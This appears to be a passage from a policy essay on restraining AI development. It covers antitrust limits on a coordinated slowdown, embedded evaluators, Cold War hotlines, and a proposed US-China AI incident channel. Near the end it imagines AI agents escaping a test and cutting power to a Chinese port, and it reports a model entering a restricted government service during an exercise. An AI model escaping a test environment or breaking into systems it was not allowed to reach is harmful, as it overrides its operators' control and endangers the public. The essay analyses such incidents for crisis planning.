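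Governments have also acted against companies for slowing down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled that year. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies were delaying technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might endanger it. The moral distinction is strong, but the engineers' case suggests that an American court might not give it much weight.

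Consumers have already sued over an alleged pact among AI developers to slow down. They have to show that the developers made an agreement, not just that they behaved similarly. In the leading case, from 2007, telephone customers claimed that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. The public record on AI also looks more like separate decisions than a pact. OpenAI stopped after its own security failures, Anthropic delayed its training weeks later, and neither announced a limit that depended on the other. Altman's remarks about coordinating a pause with rivals are the kind of evidence plaintiffs look for, but companies can discuss an agreement without making one.

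Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation, because successful plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their losses. In a trust dilemma, each developer needs good reason to believe that the others will hold back. The best reason would be a specific, mutual promise with dates, which would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Vague statements of support are legally safest, but they do the least to reassure other developers.

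Developers still have several lawful options. Each can announce its own limits, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow. They can jointly ask Congress for a law, because American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the proposed law would reduce competition. They can usually work together on safety research and testing standards, if they don't use the meetings to plan release dates. Altman was therefore right to say that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a shared schedule for slowing down. If evaluators who work inside several companies passed one company's training plans to another, a court might treat them as the channel for an illegal agreement.

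A statute would remove most of this risk, because companies that slow down to comply with a law have not conspired with anyone. Each company would also know that its American competitors face the same rule.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration moved part of the way towards Amodei's plan in the autumn by issuing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This was a notable change, as the White House had pushed back against the first essay. By Amodei's account, the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. It also let hesitant companies admit evaluators without losing face, since they could say they were following the government's advice rather than a competitor's.

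Advocating evaluators does not limit the speed of development, and Amodei's later requests suggest that the accord left that speed to the companies. At the end of November he was still asking Congress for a speed limit and a pacing rule. Johnson reports that he also suggested new legislation could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. He probably would not have needed to propose this if the government could already order a pause.

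The accord could still help a later agreement on speed. Once evaluators are working inside every frontier developer, Congress could set a limit on training and expect them to notice if a company broke it. Without them, the limit would depend on each company's own account of its training.

The political prospects improved in November, when voters elected a Democratic majority after a campaign marked by anger at AI companies and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. But Trump remains president and could veto a bill. The companies may also disagree once a bill sets specific numbers. A 90-day wait would set back a developer that relies heavily on AI for its research much more than one that doesn't, and a rule that applied only near the frontier would leave the companies just behind it free to catch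 up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, while some in Washington have been trying to override state laws on AI.

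## Hotlines and talks between the United States and China

If Congress limited the pace of AI development, the law would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. Restraint that covers both countries depends on their governments talking to each other. They would also need to talk if one country's AI caused an accident that the other might mistake for an attack.

A crisis channel is a prearranged way for two governments to reach each other quickly. Suppose two breweries draw water from the same stream, and one morning the lower brewery finds bleach in its tanks. If the upper brewery has already called to say that a barrel of bleach burst, the lower one closes its intake and waits. Without that call, the lower brewery's owner may remember last year's quarrel over prices and start planning revenge. The upper brewery can also use the call to offer to pay for the spoiled beer, which its lawyers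 would not allow in public. A channel can give leaders time to look for an off-ramp and a private way to propose one, though it is not an off-ramp in itself.

### The link between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador sent his coded reports home by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link, and it opened that August.

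The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, though it later became known as a red telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side translated what it received. Written messages gave leaders time to think and avoided the risk of interpreting errors during a live call. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour, often by sending passages of literature.

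American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, and the United States sent aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so that nobody would think America was joining the war.

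Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson responded by moving American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Leaders can use a hotline to threaten or lie as well as to reassure. When President Carter protested over the link about the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, even though those troops had just killed the Afghan leader.

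### Rules for warships

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Captains on both sides had been cutting across each other's bows and training guns on each other's ships. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned many of these practices. A ship watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Each navy had to use agreed signals to show what it was about to do and give several days' notice of dangerous exercises.

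When something went wrong, naval attachés passed on the complaint, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents. They mostly kept these discussions out of the newspapers, which made it easier to admit mistakes.

Serious incidents between American and Soviet ships became less common after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, although relations between the two countries were also improving. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet vessels crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. But the agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions, such as in February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

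The Moscow link let leaders discuss anything but set no agenda. The 1972 agreement was narrower, and its rules were clear enough for a young officer to tell whether he was breaking them. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, combine the two approaches. They are open day and night and mainly exchange notices that treaties require, such as warnings of missile tests. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) suggests that Washington and Beijing could follow this model for AI if they avoid its limitations.

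The United States and Russia extended the centres to cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived quickly, but Moscow continued to deny any interference. The centres are less useful for cyberattacks, which a government can plausibly deny, than for missile tests, which are easy to describe and hard to hide.

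### Why calls to Beijing go unanswered

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008 and an agreement to discuss safety at sea since 1998. China has often declined to use them when relations were worst. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, American officials struggled to find anyone in Beijing who would take their calls. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

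On 28 January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska, then drifted across Canada and the continental United States. The United States said it was a spy balloon, while China said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said that America's use of force had not created a suitable atmosphere for talking.

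The Chinese minister may also have refused the call simply because he had nothing reliable to say. President Biden later said that Xi Jinping hadn't known where the balloon was. If Biden was right, the minister probably couldn't have explained it either. Chinese officers also have little freedom to speak before the party leadership has settled on a position, so they can't give a caller answers in the first hours.

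The two governments disagree more fundamentally about what such channels are for. American officials usually describe them as safeguards that become more useful as relations get worse. Many Chinese officials see communication as something a country earns by behaving well, and suspend it to show displeasure. They also argue that a hotline encourages American ships and aircraft to operate near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. In June 2023 the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign militaries to stay away.

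Some invented numbers show how this could be right. Suppose the United States flies 100 patrols a year near China, each with a 1% chance of an accident, and one accident in five turns into a crisis. That makes one crisis every five years on average. If a hotline halves the chance that an accident turns into a crisis, the average falls to one every ten years. But if the hotline also makes American commanders comfortable enough to double the patrols, the average returns to one every five years, and China faces twice as many patrols.

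There is little evidence that hotlines encourage American patrols, which the navy and air force conduct for other reasons. The objection that hotlines encourage risk-taking seems even weaker for AI. An engineer deciding how to test a new model is unlikely to take more risks because diplomats have a hotline. Beijing may still suspect that a channel for discussing incidents would make a reckless American race to develop AI look responsible.

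Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, nine months after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries resumed senior talks the following month.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

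In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required neither leader to give up anything he wanted and included no way to verify compliance. It also did not cover AI systems that interpret radar or advise commanders, even though these could mislead the person making the final decision.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The researchers were already working on a plan for a formal but lightweight system of incident alerts, which they considered relatively achievable.

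The next known talks came in September. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade negotiations. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

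Holding AI talks inside trade negotiations helps because both governments have strong reasons to attend. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could interrupt discussions about safety. Treasury officials are also unlikely to be the first to learn that a model has broken into a foreign network.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. This is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for machines far more capable than people. Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent*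 (2026).

The different names let each government please its own audience, but could cause trouble if the two governments ever have to decide which systems the channel covers. The two militaries also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

American officials were careful to limit the dialogue's scope. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Trump rejecting new guardrails in public while his officials discussed them in private. Because nobody can call an alert system a slowdown, a president who has vowed to win a race may find it easier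 to accept than a limit.

### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them.

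Trump and Xi met on 19 November and talked about AI. But by early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, its participants or its results. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government had said that the incident channel was working, either.

What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen depends on who describes it:

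| Account | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Bessent, on American television | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Trump, on American television | Both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but did not define them |
| Xinhua | Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control |

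AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account of the agreement. His account is broader than the Lima statement, because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but looser. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major military actions," and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine.

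Xinhua's account of the meeting (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) includes Xi's general remark about human control but no specific agreement on military decisions. Differing accounts did little harm after the EP-3 collision because everyone could see whether the crew had gone home. They matter more here because outsiders cannot easily see how much say a human has in a military AI system.

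Trump's remark about guardrails comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also reports that he said the same day that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

Three days before the meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts saw the restrictions as a test of a fragile truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The meeting went ahead, which suggests that both governments can keep talking while they compete. But the restrictions also gave Beijing a reason to doubt that it would get anything in return for sharing information with Washington.

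### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The 1963 memorandum specified the equipment, the route and each government's duty to deliver messages. The public record of the AI channel contains much less:

| Question | What officials had said by early December 2026 | What a working agreement might say |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones; the first American proposal covered threats to national security | A short list, such as an AI agent entering the other country's power, nuclear or military networks |
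| Who sends and receives alerts? | Nothing | Two named offices, staffed day and night |
| How soon? | Swiftly, according to Bessent | Within an hour of discovery, even if the facts are incomplete |
| What must the sender disclose? | Nothing | Which systems are affected and how to stop the intrusion |
| What happens next? | Nothing | An immediate acknowledgement and regular updates |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes most of these gaps. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

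The threshold for reporting AI incidents is difficult to set. If officials report every odd thing that a model does, they will reveal a lot about their country's systems and make the important alerts easy to miss. If they report only disasters, the first real alert will pass between people who have never used the channel. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) mainly argues that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. Hourly tests gave operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline similar practice, but the test messages, which included passages from Shakespeare, did not teach them how the other side would describe an emergency.

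It is also unclear which government should report an incident involving a model whose weights are public. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the model's developer might learn of the attack from the news and could not switch the model off. Beijing would have little to report, but Washington might take its silence as a sign of guilt.

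### An accident in the middle of the night

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents one Saturday in January. At 2 a.m. in Washington, or 3 p.m. in Beijing, the agents escape the test and break into the computers that control electricity in a Chinese port city. The city and a nearby naval base lose power. Within twenty minutes, Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to an American data centre.

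The first part of this story is plausible. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said one of its models entered a restricted part of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites American and Chinese experts who warn that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's intrusion was an attack by the other side.

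At 2:40 an engineer at the company notices that the agents are connected to something they shouldn't be. She wakes her manager, who wakes a lawyer. The company must then find a government office that is open and understands the problem, and someone there must have the authority to tell a rival country that an American system has just caused a blackout there. Each step could take an hour unless everyone has agreed on it in advance. A channel between the two capitals is of little use unless the company knows whom to call in its own government.

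If the alert reaches Beijing as a request for a telephone call, the balloon episode suggests that it may go unanswered. A written message has a better chance of getting through, because a duty officer can read and forward it without deciding whether to talk.

How much the alert helps depends on what it contains. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 50% chance that the blackout is an attack. They think the United States would send an alert within an hour in 80% of accidents, and would send a false one as a cover story in 40% of attacks. A message saying only that the blackout was an accident would lower their estimate to 33%. But the message could also list the machines the agents are using and the passwords they have stolen, which would let Chinese engineers shut the agents out. An attacker who sent that would sabotage its own operation, so it might do so in only 5% of attacks. The estimate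 would then fall to 6%.

The channel could also make things worse. If Chinese officials expected at least an alert without details and an hour passed without one, their estimate of the probability of an attack would rise from 50% to 75%. Before the channel existed, silence would have barely changed their estimate. Governments should therefore be slow to promise prompt warnings until their companies can supply the facts.

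Once the agents have stopped, the two governments still have to settle the matter. Washington could privately offer to suspend the company's tests and share its records of what the agents did. Beijing could announce that its engineers had repaired a fault and decide later how much to say about the cause. Neither would want to negotiate this in public. If a journalist reported the incident before the governments reached an agreement, Chinese leaders might feel pressure to retaliate for something they already believed was an accident.

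A government could also abuse the channel by sending a false alert that passes off deliberate sabotage as a runaway model. Each false alert would make later true ones less convincing, so a government that expects to need the channel has a reason not to abuse it. That reason is weaker for a government that thinks the race is almost over.

### What analysts expect

Few analysts expect the talks to slow the AI race. Sarah Kreps said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Other analysts in the article thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon.

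The history of the dialogue supports them. The two countries took more than two years after the Geneva talks to agree on an alert channel, and the agreement left out the subjects that matter most to the race, including chips and limits on training. An alert channel does not change the payoffs of racing, and it gives little evidence of whether a rival will hold back.

Those who see an opening for cooperation usually have smaller aims. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested, according to EconoTimes, that it could begin with sharing nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even this. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to make stability more durable. Officials who had met several times to discuss testing methods would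 at least know whom to contact if they later wanted to propose something harder.

The case for an incident channel is modest but convincing. The channel requires neither country to give up its lead or admit inspectors, so it avoids the problem of exposure that blocks more ambitious agreements. It would be useful even if both governments intended to keep racing, because neither wants a war over another country's software bug. The danger is that leaders will cite the channel as proof that they have dealt with the risk. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could have named the offices responsible and settled what counts as an incident.

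### Britain's proposed compact

Britain has proposed bringing in more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

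The G20 includes both the United States and China, and both presidents have spoken in favour of human control. But the phrase has been easy to agree on because nobody has had to say what it forbids. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control."

The part on incidents may have the best chance. Washington and Beijing still need to define a reportable incident, and each may hesitate to accept the other's definition. In the Chinese and Japanese survey experiments, leaders lost less support when they accepted a mediator's proposal. A British draft that twenty governments had discussed could serve the same purpose, and the United States could use its definition in a bilateral channel without accepting any international regulator.
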